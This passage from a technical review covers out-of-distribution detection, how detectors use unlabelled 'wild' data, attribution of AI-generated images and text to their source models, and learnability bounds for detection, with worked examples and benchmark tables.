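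A clustering algorithm then groups the rejected faces, using the I-JEPA features and a description of each image's fine pixel structure. It found ten groups, and 87.7% of the faces came from the most common generator in their group, a measure called purity. The algorithm put two generators in one group and split another across two. Half of the unknown faces never reached this stage because the classifier had accepted them as known.

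A version for deployment holds rejected images in a buffer and first compares each one with the groups it has already found. Once 700 unmatched images have accumulated, the system clusters them, and a group counts as a new generator if it is compact and has at least 300 members. Starting with seven discovered generators, the system found the other three.

Two competing methods, SimGCD and ProtoGCD, were trained with unlabelled faces from the unknown generators but had lower purity, at 81.2% and 76.2%. The methods also used different features, so these results don't show that unlabelled training data is useless. Features made a large difference in a separate test, where the pixel descriptions alone gave a purity of 70%, raw I-JEPA features 36%, and the combination 89%.

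Images on the internet have often been compressed, cropped or resized. One such edit reduced purity from 89% to 47%, and three reduced it to 29%. A wild set of edited images would be harder to learn from than the clean collections in these experiments.

Other researchers make the unlabelled mixture part of the task. *Learning Counterfactually Decoupled Attention for Open-world Model Attribution* (2025) uses a face-forgery benchmark in which a known forgery method typically has 7,500 labelled and 2,500 unlabelled images, while a new one has 7,500 unlabelled images. The system must attribute images from both known and new methods.

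### Collecting a few labels instead

When a new generator is open to the public, a developer can make images with it and label them. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many generators so that it can recognise a new one from about ten examples without retraining. Its dataset covers 45 generators but deliberately leaves out fine-tuned versions, which are among the hardest cases for Livne and colleagues.

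Livne and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their network on ten labelled images from each of nine generators, reaching 72% accuracy. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, 150 labelled images per generator gave an F1 score of 95% on GLIDE but only 32% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, when the network had trained on neither. Scores were also poor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong.

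So a few labelled images work best for distinctive generators. Unlike a wild set, they also require someone to know that the new generator exists. Fei, Dai and colleagues study the related task of checking whether an image came from one specific model not seen in training.

### A statistical test for text

For text, there is a way to answer "this model or not?" without any examples from other sources. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, use the probabilities that a language model A gives to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. The test compares two averages over a text of N tokens:

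- the *log-perplexity*, −(1/N) Σ log p_n(actual token), which measures how surprising the text is to A,
- the *average entropy*, (1/N) Σ_n Σ_y −p_n(y) log p_n(y), which is how surprising A would expect its own choices to be at the same points.

If A wrote the text, the log-perplexity should be close to the average entropy. The test attributes the text to A if the two differ by at most t, and otherwise returns "not A". For example, if the average entropy is 2.0 and t is 0.3, the test attributes a text with a log-perplexity of 2.1 to A, but not one with 2.9.

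Radvand and colleagues prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. For texts that A did write, the miss rate is at most

2 exp(−N t² / (c log K)²)

where K is the number of possible tokens, c is about 8.2, and t is less than c log K. With 128,000 possible tokens and t = 0.5, the bound falls below 5% only after about 136,000 tokens. At 300 tokens it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

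The guarantee against false attributions assumes that the unknown source's text has an average surprise under A that differs from A's entropy by more than a fixed amount. A source can be quite different from A and still violate this assumption. Suppose A chooses tokens a, b and c with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, and another source uses only a and b, equally often. A's entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The other source's text also has an average surprise under A of 1.5 bits, because half its tokens are a, with a surprise of 1 bit, and half are b, with a surprise of 2 bits. The test would attribute that text to A however long it was, even though A is very unlikely to produce a long text without any c's.

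In practice the test does much better than its bounds guarantee. Radvand and colleagues gave three language models the first 30 tokens of human-written texts and had each model write a 300-token version. In eight of nine combinations of model and type of text, the test recognised between 90% and 100% of the model's texts while falsely attributing at most 1% of human texts. In the ninth, it recognised 72% of the Wikipedia passages written by Qwen, the largest model. Factual text leaves less room for a model's writing to differ from a person's.

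These experiments use only human writing as the "not A" case. They also use a one-sided version of the test, which attributes a text to A unless it is much more surprising than expected. The test could therefore wrongly attribute another language model's text to A if that text is very predictable.

A separate experiment does compare language models with one another, but its test requires knowing all four candidates and having their probabilities. It attributes each text to the model under which the text is least surprising. False attributions never exceeded 2%, but the test missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia passages. Llama 2, a model from the same family, was among the candidates.

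## Do the detectors recognise unknowns that were absent from the wild set?

The detectors only partly recognise unknowns that were absent from the wild set. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, WOODS accepts about 12% of unknown images when its wild set contains other images from the same dataset, but about 54% when it contains random web images instead. The latter result is still better than that of the energy score without wild data, but some detectors that need no extra data do about as well. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, much more of the benefit carries over to unknowns absent from the wild set.

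### WOODS with and without the test dataset in the wild set

In the main test of WOODS, each of the five datasets had its own wild set and its own detector. To test detection of unknowns that were absent from the wild set, Katz-Samuels and colleagues made a single wild set by mixing known images with random web images, again with π = 0.1. They used it to train one detector, which they tested on all five datasets.

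The table gives FPR95 in percent. The first two columns come from Du and colleagues and show results for two scores that use no wild data. These are the energy score and ASH, which discards most of the outputs of a late layer in a trained network before computing the energy.

| Test unknowns | Energy score, no wild set | ASH, no wild set | WOODS, observed | WOODS, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.82 | 21.36 | 0.52 | 71.67 |
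| Scenes, shrunk | 79.47 | 68.18 | 0.38 | 59.27 |
| Scenes, cropped | 35.32 | 15.27 | 0.93 | 15.03 |
| Textures | 79.41 | 40.87 | 17.92 | 61.38 |
| Places365 | 80.56 | 68.37 | 37.90 | 64.19 |
| Average | 72.12 | 42.81 | 11.53 | 54.31 |

Compared with the energy score, WOODS lowers FPR95 by 61 points on observed unknowns and by 18 points, about 30% as much, on unseen ones. The gain on unseen unknowns is similar across datasets, ranging from 14 to 20 points. Training on web images therefore seems to teach the network something general about unknown images, though much less than it learns from the test dataset itself.

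ASH has a lower average than WOODS on unseen unknowns, but its lead comes entirely from house numbers and textures. WOODS does better on the shrunken scenes and Places365, and the two are level on the cropped scenes. Their average AUROCs are almost the same, at 0.878 for ASH and 0.874 for WOODS. ASH does not always help. When Wang and colleagues combined it with the largest logit as the score for a CIFAR-10 classifier, average AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.893.

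The methods without wild data also had twice as many labelled images, but this advantage looks small, since their network classified 76.0% of the known images correctly and WOODS classified 75.6%. A developer could in principle combine the two approaches by applying ASH to a network trained on wild data, because ASH only changes how a trained network scores an image.

The 43-point gap between the last two columns has more than one cause. The unseen test uses unknowns that were absent from the wild set, but it also replaces a narrow wild set with a very varied one. A network can learn what house numbers look like far more easily than what random web images have in common. WOODS had an FPR95 of 55.5% on other images from the same web collection, which are observed unknowns, and this was slightly worse than its average on the five unseen datasets. Training time also differed, with 100 epochs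 for the observed test and 50 for the unseen one.

To isolate the effect of novelty, a researcher could add house numbers to the web images, retrain, and measure how much FPR95 on house numbers falls. Another test would be to train on a wild set of house numbers and then try the detector on textures. This matches the situation of a developer whose wild set contains only one kind of unknown. The 54% figure may be too optimistic for that situation, because random web images are far more varied.

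### How much a cleaner wild set helps

Katz-Samuels and colleagues repeated the unseen test with different mixing ratios. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five datasets.

| π | Outlier exposure | Energy-based training | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
| 0.2 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| 0.1 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.05 | 75.4 | 64.9 | 59.1 |

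Even when the outliers include no known images, all three methods accept nearly half of the unseen unknowns, so contamination explains only part of the difficulty. A perfect filter for the wild set would still have left FPR95 far above the 12% that WOODS reaches on observed unknowns.

Handling contamination well still matters. When π falls from 1.0 to 0.1, FPR95 rises by 29 points for outlier exposure but by only 8 for WOODS. At π = 0.1, outlier exposure is no better than the energy score with no wild data. It improves on the largest softmax probability, which had an average FPR95 of 80% without wild data, but a developer could get a bigger improvement by changing the score without retraining the network.

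### CIFAR-10 and SAL

The results are much better when the known data is CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues ran SAL on the same unseen test, again with web images in the wild set and π = 0.1. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The first two columns are averages over the five test datasets, and the third is for held-out images from the web collection.

| Method | Observed: test dataset in the wild set | Unseen: web images in the wild set | Observed: held-out web images |
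|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 7.4 | 17.9 | 30.7 |
| Energy-based training | 8.5 | 13.3 | 24.6 |
| WOODS | 3.8 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

The energy score without wild data has an average FPR95 of 32.9% here, so WOODS keeps about 80% of its gain on unseen unknowns, compared with 30% for CIFAR-100. One plausible reason is that ten broad classes cover only a small part of what people photograph, so a random web image is usually clearly unknown. With a hundred known classes, more web images resemble one of them, and the network has to learn a more complicated boundary.

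All four methods did worse on held-out web images than on the five unseen datasets. Unknowns like those a detector trained on can therefore be harder to detect than unknowns it has never seen. A comparison of observed and unseen unknowns has to use the same test images for both, or it may compare an easy dataset with a hard one.

SAL's advantage over WOODS is smaller on unknowns that were absent from the wild set. Its FPR95 is about half that of WOODS on held-out web images, but only about a fifth lower on the unseen datasets. SAL accepts fewer unknown images on four of these five datasets, with the largest gains on textures (11.6% compared with 17.9%) and Places365 (14.8% compared with 19.1%). However, WOODS has a slightly higher average AUROC (0.979 compared with 0.975).

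SAL adds a new detection layer, as the WOODS variant does, and still performs well on unseen unknowns in these results. Its slightly lower AUROC gives some support to the worry that such a layer makes a detector worse at recognising them, but the effect is small, at least with CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, a method that uses no wild data does almost as well as WOODS does on unseen unknowns. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, the strongest such method is KNN+. It trains a network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of similar images together, and scores an image by its distance to the k-th nearest training sample. Its average FPR95 is 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for WOODS on unseen unknowns, but it used twice as many labelled images as WOODS.

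### Two versions of the same photographs

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Du and colleagues used a different test for unseen unknowns. They took two variants of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects and animals, one with cropped pictures and the other with resized ones. They put one variant in the wild set and tested on the other. The table gives FPR95 in percent for SAL and two earlier methods that also learn from unlabelled data.

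| Method | Cropped in the wild set, resized in the test | Resized in the wild set, cropped in the test |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| TSL | 57.5 | 29.5 |
| SAL | 43.1 | 19.3 |

This is a weak test of recognising new classes, because the two variants show the same kinds of things and differ mainly in how the pictures were prepared. A detector that had learned what the unknown objects look like should have rejected the resized pictures easily, but SAL accepted 43% of them. It accepted at most 0.6% in a comparison based on the same experimental design, with cropped or shrunken scenes as observed unknowns.

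The detector had therefore learned much about how cropped pictures look that did not apply to resized ones. A small crop from a large photograph often shows a patch of surface or background, whereas a shrunken photograph shows whole objects, as the CIFAR images do. That would also explain why the resized pictures are harder to reject. The pattern is the same with the energy score for the shrunken and cropped scenes.

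Calling the second variant an unseen dataset exaggerates how new its classes are. But even this change, which a person would hardly regard as a new kind of unknown, raised the error rate considerably.

### Outlier exposure on small and large benchmarks

Outlier exposure has a reputation for detecting unknowns that were absent from training. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on the usual small benchmarks. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without outlier exposure and tested them on six other datasets, using the largest logit as the score. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.986.

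In open-set recognition tests, AUROC rose from 0.925 to 0.963 with some of the CIFAR-10 classes held back, but fell from 0.813 to 0.802 on Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset in this group.

The problem became clearer on four larger benchmarks with higher-resolution photographs. One uses the thousand classes of ImageNet as known classes and takes its unknowns from a larger version of ImageNet. The other three split bird species, car models and aircraft types, respectively, into known and unknown classes. Wang and colleagues tried two sources of outliers, Places (scene photographs) and YFCC15M (15 million photographs from Flickr). The table shows AUROC for each benchmark, averaged over an easy and a hard set of unknown classes.

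| Known data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure with Places | Outlier exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.760 |
| Birds | 0.838 | 0.765 | 0.727 |
| Cars | 0.881 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Aircraft | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.704 |
| Average | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.742 |

(The paper prints averages of 0.808 and 0.711 for the last two columns, which do not match its own rows.)

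Outlier exposure helped only on ImageNet with scenes from Places as the outliers, and only slightly. With YFCC15M, it made detection worse on all four benchmarks, by 16 points for aircraft. It also made the network worse at detecting known classes in an unfamiliar style or with added noise. The average AUROC for that task fell from 0.773 to 0.712 with Places and to 0.731 with YFCC15M.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to overlap between the training outliers and the test unknowns. On the small benchmarks, the two lie close together in the network's feature space, so the test unknowns are less new than they seem. On the large benchmarks, it is hard to find a collection of outliers that covers the range of unknowns. For example, a network can't learn how an unknown species of sparrow differs from a known one by training on images of landscapes and kitchens.

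Their analysis of the network's layers fits this account. House numbers produce unusual activity in the early layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which respond to edges and textures, but activity in the later layers is closer to that for known images. Classes held back from CIFAR-10 produce normal activity in the early layers and differ only later on. Outlier exposure makes the later layers separate unknown images from known ones more clearly. This can help with an unfamiliar bird only if training on the outliers makes the later layers respond to the details that matter, and pictures of places contain few of those details.

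Lack of overlap explains only why the outliers might not help. Label noise in the wild set may partly explain why they do harm. Fifteen million photographs from Flickr probably include many birds, cars and aircraft, some of them from the known classes. Outlier exposure would then train the classifier to be uncertain about things it should recognise.

This study tested outliers collected elsewhere rather than wild data from where the classifier is used. Images sent to a bird classifier would include species it doesn't know, which are much more relevant than landscapes. The results on large benchmarks therefore support using wild data, provided that future unknowns resemble those already collected. They also suggest that a larger or more general collection of outliers may not be an adequate substitute.

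### Why learning about one unknown may not help with another

Suppose a network describes each image by two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for known images. One kind of unknown, A, has a mean of 3 on the first feature and matches known images on the second. Another kind, B, matches known images on the first feature and has a mean of 3 on the second.

If the wild set contains only A, the best detector ignores the second feature. It rejects any image whose first feature is above 1.64, which includes 5% of known images. It wrongly accepts 9% of A and 95% of B. The rate for B is the same as for known images because B looks like them on the first feature.

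A detector without wild data could instead reject images that are far from the centre in any direction. At the same false-alarm rate, it would miss 23% of A and of B. Compared with this detector, training on A more than halves the error on A but quadruples the error on B. If the wild set contained both kinds, the detector could learn to use both features.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They used the Mahalanobis distance to detect unknowns with networks trained on ImageNet, then kept a limited number of directions in feature space, chosen with access to the unknown images. This raised AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the useful directions depended on the kind of unknown. For one network, the 32 directions that best captured ImageNet and a set of other object classes improved detection of those other classes but worsened detection of textures and of photographs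 of plants and animals.

They also tested the simplest way of learning from unknowns, which is to add an extra class for them. They trained a classifier on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. They then tested it on the other 96 classes. The classifier put bottles and cans in the unknown class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

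Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only if the unknowns in training are very similar to those in use. Their experiment shows how this approach fails, but it uses only two classes of outliers, which is an extreme case. A network that must separate a hundred known classes from hundreds of unknown ones has to learn many more features, and some of these may apply to new unknowns. The WOODS results on CIFAR-10 show that this can happen.

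Their test of outlier exposure used a more realistic set of outliers, TIN-597, and followed the design of the 2023 benchmark OpenOOD v1.5. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most test datasets. It did not help with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look nothing like photographs.

This benefit came with lower classification accuracy, which detection measures don't capture. Accuracy on known classes in unfamiliar styles fell by more than 10%, as described earlier, and accuracy on ordinary known images also fell significantly. For a system that should cope with fog or a new camera, these losses could outweigh better rejection of new classes.

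### Can more varied outliers close the gap?

Varying a detector's outliers can help if it fails because they were too narrow. In the experiments by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, this helped only up to a point, perhaps because extra variety is useless once it no longer adds relevant features.

Several methods, including the one by Zhu, Yu and colleagues, create variety from the outliers that a developer already has. Wang and colleagues describe others with related aims:

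- ATOM looks for the most informative outliers in a large collection and trains against adversarial ones, which are images with small changes designed to fool the network.
- POEM uses posterior sampling, a way of choosing outliers that takes account of uncertainty about where the boundary lies, to learn a better boundary between known and unknown images.
- DAL considers all the distributions within a certain distance of the outlier set and trains on the one that the network handles worst.
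- DOE gets a similar effect by slightly changing the network itself, which alters the features of the outliers.

These methods extend the area that the outliers cover, but they start from the outliers the developer supplied. In the example with two features, moving A a short way in every direction would teach the detector a little about the second feature. It would produce B only if the changes were large, and large arbitrary changes to an image mostly produce pictures that don't look like real photographs.

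Varied outliers clearly help detectors recognise unseen unknowns on small benchmarks, where outlier exposure with random web images came close to perfect AUROC for CIFAR-10. Variety is not sufficient, however. On Wang and colleagues' large benchmarks, YFCC15M gave worse results than the other outlier collection, even though it was probably more varied. Detection depends on whether the outliers differ from the known classes in the same ways as future unknowns will.

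### Large pretrained networks

General knowledge may also come from pretraining, in which a network learns from a huge collection of images before it is adapted to the known classes. The network may then already have features that distinguish a new class, even if it would not have learned them from the labelled data or the wild set.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, using the thousand classes of ImageNet as the known classes. The networks included CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2, which Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. One set of unknowns, ImageNet-OOD, contains object classes from the larger ImageNet that do not overlap with the known thousand. The table gives the range of FPR95 over four standard scores, none of which uses wild data.

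| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77–82% | 52–66% |
| CLIP, large version | 63–72% | 44–54% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 45–56% | 33–48% |

Pretraining helps, and the largest network is clearly the best of the three, but it still accepts about half of the new object classes. To test how much of this error came from the scores, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features of both known and unknown images. Even with DINOv2, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95. No detector has such labelled unknowns in practice, but the classifier outperformed the standard scores by enough to show that the features contain much more information than the scores use.

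A suitable wild set could help a detector use that information, but the detector may learn to use only the features relevant to the observed unknowns, as in the example above. These tests cover only CLIP's image encoder. A detector that also uses the text encoder, for instance by comparing a picture with the written names of classes, could give different results.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which classes a network has not seen. Some of the best networks in a wider comparison of 54 networks had trained on the larger ImageNet collection before their developers adapted them to the thousand known classes. The unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD come from the same collection, so these networks had already trained on them. Their AUROC was much higher than that of networks that classified the known images about equally well. A developer might welcome that improvement, but it is weak evidence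 of how well the networks would detect classes that appeared after pretraining.

### What a sound test must hold out

The test has to hold out whole classes or sources, not just individual images. If a researcher randomly divides a pool of unknown images between the wild set and the test set, every source ends up in both, and the test measures only observed unknowns.

The best design holds out each unknown source in turn. With ten sources, for example, the researcher trains one detector with all ten in the wild set and another with nine, keeping π and the total number of images the same. The researcher then tests both detectors on the same images from the tenth source, so a difference between their results comes from whether that source was in the wild set. The researcher should also test a detector trained on the same labelled images without wild data, to see whether the other nine sources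 helped at all.

The precision of these averages depends more on the number of datasets than on the number of images in each. WOODS's FPR95 on the five unseen datasets ranges from 15% to 72%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. If these datasets were a random sample of the unknowns a system might encounter, the average of 54% would have a standard error of about 10 points, even with unlimited images from each. ASH's lead of 11.5 points over WOODS has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily disappear with other datasets. WOODS's improvement over the energy score is similar on all five datasets, so its average of 18 points is much more certain, with a standard error of about 1.

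However, three of those five datasets contain scenes, and two of the three come from the same collection. The five are therefore not really independent kinds of unknown, and scenes make up three fifths of the average. **Look-alike datasets** like these should count as one source, and if the test keeps any of them out of the wild set, it should keep out all of them. The same applies to the two variants of Tiny ImageNet.

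Dataset names are a poor guide to similarity. Wang and colleagues measured distances between datasets in feature space, and researchers could use these distances to report results for near and distant unknowns separately. Wang and colleagues also recommend separating new classes from changes in appearance. When a network trained on ImageNet rejects pictures from Places, it may be reacting to the unfamiliar content or to the different style of photograph. Their bird, car and aircraft benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because the known and unknown classes come from the same collection.

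The **tuning data** for WOODS, in both the main and the unseen test, were images that Katz-Samuels and colleagues knew to be unknown. A developer with only a wild set would not have such images. They were held-out web images, so the five test datasets stayed unseen. Settings that work best for the observed unknowns may also be wrong for new ones, for example if they let the network train until it has learned the peculiarities of the wild set. A stricter test would tune on only known images and the unlabelled wild set, and a second test could tune on sources that appear in neither the wild set nor the final test. The same rule should apply to methods without wild data, because they also have settings to choose, such as how much ASH discards.

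For a pretrained network, the researcher should also check what the pretraining data contained. If that is impossible, as it often is for commercial networks, testing on a class that did not exist during pretraining gives better evidence than testing on a class missing from the official list.

Release order matters for the wild set too. A random division of sources can put a later release in training and an earlier one in the test. In the study of image generators by Livne and colleagues, Midjourney 7 was a known generator when the test held out Midjourney 6. A company, by contrast, has images from existing generators and must recognise the next one. A realistic evaluation would close the wild set on a fixed date, finish all tuning, and then test only on sources released afterwards. It should report new versions of familiar generators separately from entirely new ones, because a detector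 may mistake a new version for its predecessor.

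## Can any guarantee cover unknowns that were never sampled?

A guarantee can cover unknowns that were never sampled, but only under an assumption about where they lie. The guarantees for WOODS and SAL cover only the unknowns in the wild set. An example with single-number inputs shows why the assumption matters. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The unknowns in the wild set follow N(4, 1), and a second kind of unknown, absent from the wild set, follows N(−4, 1).

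| Test | Known inputs rejected | Observed unknowns caught | Unseen unknowns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the wild set: reject x above 1.645 | 5% | 99% | almost none |
| Learned from known data only: reject x above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 5% | 98% | 98% |

By the Neyman-Pearson argument, the first test is the best possible one for the observed unknowns, but it detects fewer than one in a hundred million of the unseen ones. It scores the unseen unknowns as more typical of the known data than the known data itself, so its AUROC on them is 0.002, far worse than guessing.

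The first test relies on future unknowns resembling those in the wild set. The second is a level-set detector, so it relies on unknowns being spread evenly along the line. If a third kind of unknown clustered tightly around 0, both tests would accept nearly all of it. Any detector that accepts some inputs will fail completely on unknowns that occur only among those inputs.

### When is detection learnable?

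Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper that asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unknowns from known data alone. The algorithm receives n labelled known samples and chooses a detector from a given family. It must cope with a whole set of possible situations, each with its own known distribution, unknown distribution and share of unknowns π. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm satisfies

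average of (error of the chosen detector − lowest error in the family) ≤ ε(n)

in every situation, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The error counts both false alarms and misses, weighted by how common known and unknown inputs are. The theory leaves out wild sets, but it still applies to unseen unknowns if nothing links them to the observed ones.

Overlap between known and unknown inputs makes this impossible, even for an algorithm designed for just one pair of distributions. Take N(0, 1) as known and N(4, 1) as unknown, and let π be the fraction of inputs that are unknown. The best threshold is 2 if π is 0.5, but 3.15 if π is 0.01. Known samples contain no information about π, however many there are, so the algorithm has to choose the same threshold in both cases. If it chooses 2 and π is 0.01, it gets 2.3% of inputs wrong, compared with 0.3% for the best threshold.

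AUROC doesn't depend on π, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it when different unknowns need different rankings. Ranking by x gives an AUROC of 0.998 when the unknowns follow N(4, 1), and ranking by −x gives the same when they follow N(−4, 1). If either kind could appear, an algorithm can rank inputs by their distance from 0, which gives 0.995 on both. The problem still counts as not learnable, because the small gap between 0.995 and 0.998 remains however much training data there is. So an impossibility theorem of this kind doesn't imply that detectors must perform badly.

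A guarantee needs more than the assumption that known and unknown inputs don't overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for one narrow gap, and all the unknowns lie in that gap. If the gap is much narrower than the distance between samples, the samples look the same with or without it. A detector that accepts everything between the samples misses every unknown, but rejecting everything between them would mean rejecting almost all known inputs.

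Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in this case for many families of limited flexibility. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to any family, even if the number of samples needed is allowed to differ between situations. The algorithm must stop collecting samples at some point, and it could always have missed a narrower gap.

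### Restrictions that make it possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also show which further assumptions make detection learnable. All the rows below assume no overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the situation? | Learnable with one sample size for all situations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known and unknown inputs are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
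| Known or unknown inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| The known region is convex and known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Each assumption rules out the narrow gap in a different way. A minimum distance makes the gap wide. A smooth density cannot drop to zero and rise again within a tiny space, and smoothly distributed unknowns cannot all fit into a space that small. A convex region has no gaps.

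If every unknown is at least τ away from every known input, the algorithm can accept only inputs that lie less than τ from a known training sample. It then never accepts an unknown, and it raises fewer false alarms as the samples fill the known region. If that region is a line of length 1 and τ is 0.1, ten samples are enough, as long as one falls in each tenth of the line. But if the region is a ten-dimensional cube, with one dimension per feature, dividing each side into tenths gives ten billion cells. The guarantee is useful only if real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images.

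Fang and colleagues also show that, for fully connected neural networks and no overlap between known and unknown inputs, detection is learnable for some network size exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect success with a realistic number of samples. Another of their conditions puts upper and lower limits on the combined density of known and unknown inputs, so if the two don't overlap, unknowns must occupy all the space that known inputs leave empty. If the family of detectors is also limited in complexity and contains one that makes no errors, the excess error shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n.

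Unknown classes that resemble the known ones may overlap with them, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible in such cases. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers and similarly found that no detector was best throughout.

### Filling the empty space with artificial unknowns

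*Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the assumption about empty space explicit. Its method generates artificial points across the input space, estimates how common known samples are near each, and uses the points where they are absent or very rare as training examples of "unknown". In the ideal version, these artificial unknowns are spread evenly outside the known region, much like the artificial points that Blanchard and colleagues added to their wild sets.

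Their first bound on the difference between the estimated error and the true error includes a term for the mismatch between artificial and real unknowns. For any two detectors in the family, we can compare how often they disagree on artificial unknowns with how often they disagree on real ones. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs. More known samples don't reduce it, and nobody can measure it without samples of the real unknowns.

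A second bound removes the term by assuming that some detector in the family separates known from unknown inputs perfectly across the whole space. It also requires the artificial points to cover every place where real unknowns can occur. If a detector is right everywhere, its error doesn't depend on which unknowns occur more often.

For example, suppose known inputs lie between −3 and 3 and artificial points between −10 and 10. A rule with two thresholds can correctly reject unknowns on both sides of the known inputs. A family of rules with only one threshold violates the assumption, because no such rule can reject both sides. An unknown at 12 violates the coverage condition because it lies outside the range of the artificial points.

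Under these assumptions, the excess error shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, apart from a term for regions where known inputs are rare but not absent. Lowering the cutoff for "rare" shrinks this term but multiplies the sampling error. Fang, Lu and colleagues list the case without a perfect detector as an open problem. The later work on learnability answers part of it by showing that, for some network families and a single known class, detection under the density limits is learnable only if a perfect detector exists.

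The practical method, AOSR, generates random points in a network's feature space, where they are less like noise than random pixels are. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its F1 scores on four sets of unknowns averaged 0.82, about the same as the best competing method's. But overlap is again a problem in feature space, because a network can give a new class the same features as a known one.

### A bound on missed unknowns

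*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses a wild set to guarantee a limit on the miss rate. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with high probability and up to a small error. The paper's example is a survey of freshwater insects in which scientists want to catch 95% of specimens from new species and can estimate how common such specimens are.

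The method starts with any anomaly score, where higher means more unusual. For each threshold, it estimates the miss rate by the subtraction described earlier, using the shares of wild and known samples that score below the threshold. It then picks the highest threshold with an estimated miss rate of at most q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most q + ε if the known set and the wild set each contain more than

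n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

samples. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 7,900 samples at π = 0.5, 315,000 at π = 0.1 and 35 million at π = 0.01.

An upper bound on π is enough if, at every threshold, the score flags at least as large a share of wild samples as of known ones. But the bound has to be tight. In the example on the line, with x as the score, π = 0.1 and q = 5%, the threshold is 2.36 and the detector rejects 0.9% of known inputs. If the developer assumes π is 0.11, the threshold falls to 0.12 and the detector rejects 45% of them. This happens because the subtraction now leaves one in eleven of the supposed unknowns looking exactly like known inputs, which is more than the 5% that the detector may miss.

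Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, saw the same effect on real datasets. Overestimating π by up to one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 25 points, while the detection rate rose by at most five. Blanchard and colleagues proved that data alone cannot, in general, provide a useful upper bound on π, so the bound has to come from outside knowledge.

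The guarantee holds even for a poor anomaly score, but the false-alarm rate may then be too high for the detector to be useful. With the correct π and q = 5%, the false-alarm rate on six standard datasets ranged from 0.06% to 85%.

The guarantee still holds if π changes after training, provided that future unknowns fall below the threshold no more often than those in the wild set. Unknowns from the same distribution meet this condition, but unknowns from a different one may not. In the example, the threshold learned from N(4, 1) also catches 95% of N(−4, 1) if the score is the distance from 0, but almost none of it if the score is x. The guarantee for N(4, 1) is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the threshold will catch N(−4, 1).

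Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues add that a guarantee of this kind makes no sense against an adversary, whose inputs don't follow a fixed distribution. New image generators may not follow one either. A developer could treat generators as a random sample and test a finished detector on ten that weren't used in training. If the next generator came from the same population, the chance that its miss rate would exceed all ten measured rates would be at most 1 in 11. But newer generators probably differ systematically from older ones, and the highest of the ten rates may be close to 100%, as the highest rate was in the tests by Livne and colleagues.

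### Do more varied outliers lower the error?

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, analyse detectors trained on an auxiliary outlier set that covers only some of the possible unknowns. Their bound has the form

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + distribution-shift error + complexity of the family + sampling error + constant

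Good training can reduce the first two terms. The distribution-shift error concerns unknowns that the outlier set doesn't cover. It is the highest rate at which any detector that does best on the training distribution disagrees, on test inputs, with the best detector for the test distribution.

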